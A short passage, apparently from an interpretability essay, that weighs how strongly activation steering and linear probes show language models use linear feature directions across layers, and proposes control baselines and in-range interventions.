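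Steering gives more direct evidence that models use linear directions. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge. But that feature came from a middle layer, and steering for sentiment and for less toxic text worked best in middle layers and declined towards the end. In one broad study of a 28-layer model, covering properties such as truthfulness and refusal, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Successful steering in middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the last layers also use linear directions.

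The main argument against relying on linear methods is that a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned or uses. Random layers make many properties readable, and interference may create readable combinations of features. Noise that would ruin a readout of all the features also barely affects a probe for one feature. This matters most in deep layers, where noise has had the most layers to build up. Methods that assume linear steps between layers also leave out error correction, which may be why deep layers are readable at all.

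The objections are much stronger against broad claims than against narrow ones. If a probe at layer 60 clearly beats the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and also works on new combinations of features, then training has made that property linearly readable at that layer for that kind of input. To show that the model uses the property, researchers still have to intervene at layer 60. The change should preferably be no larger than the feature's normal range, so that the intervention doesn't create much interference.
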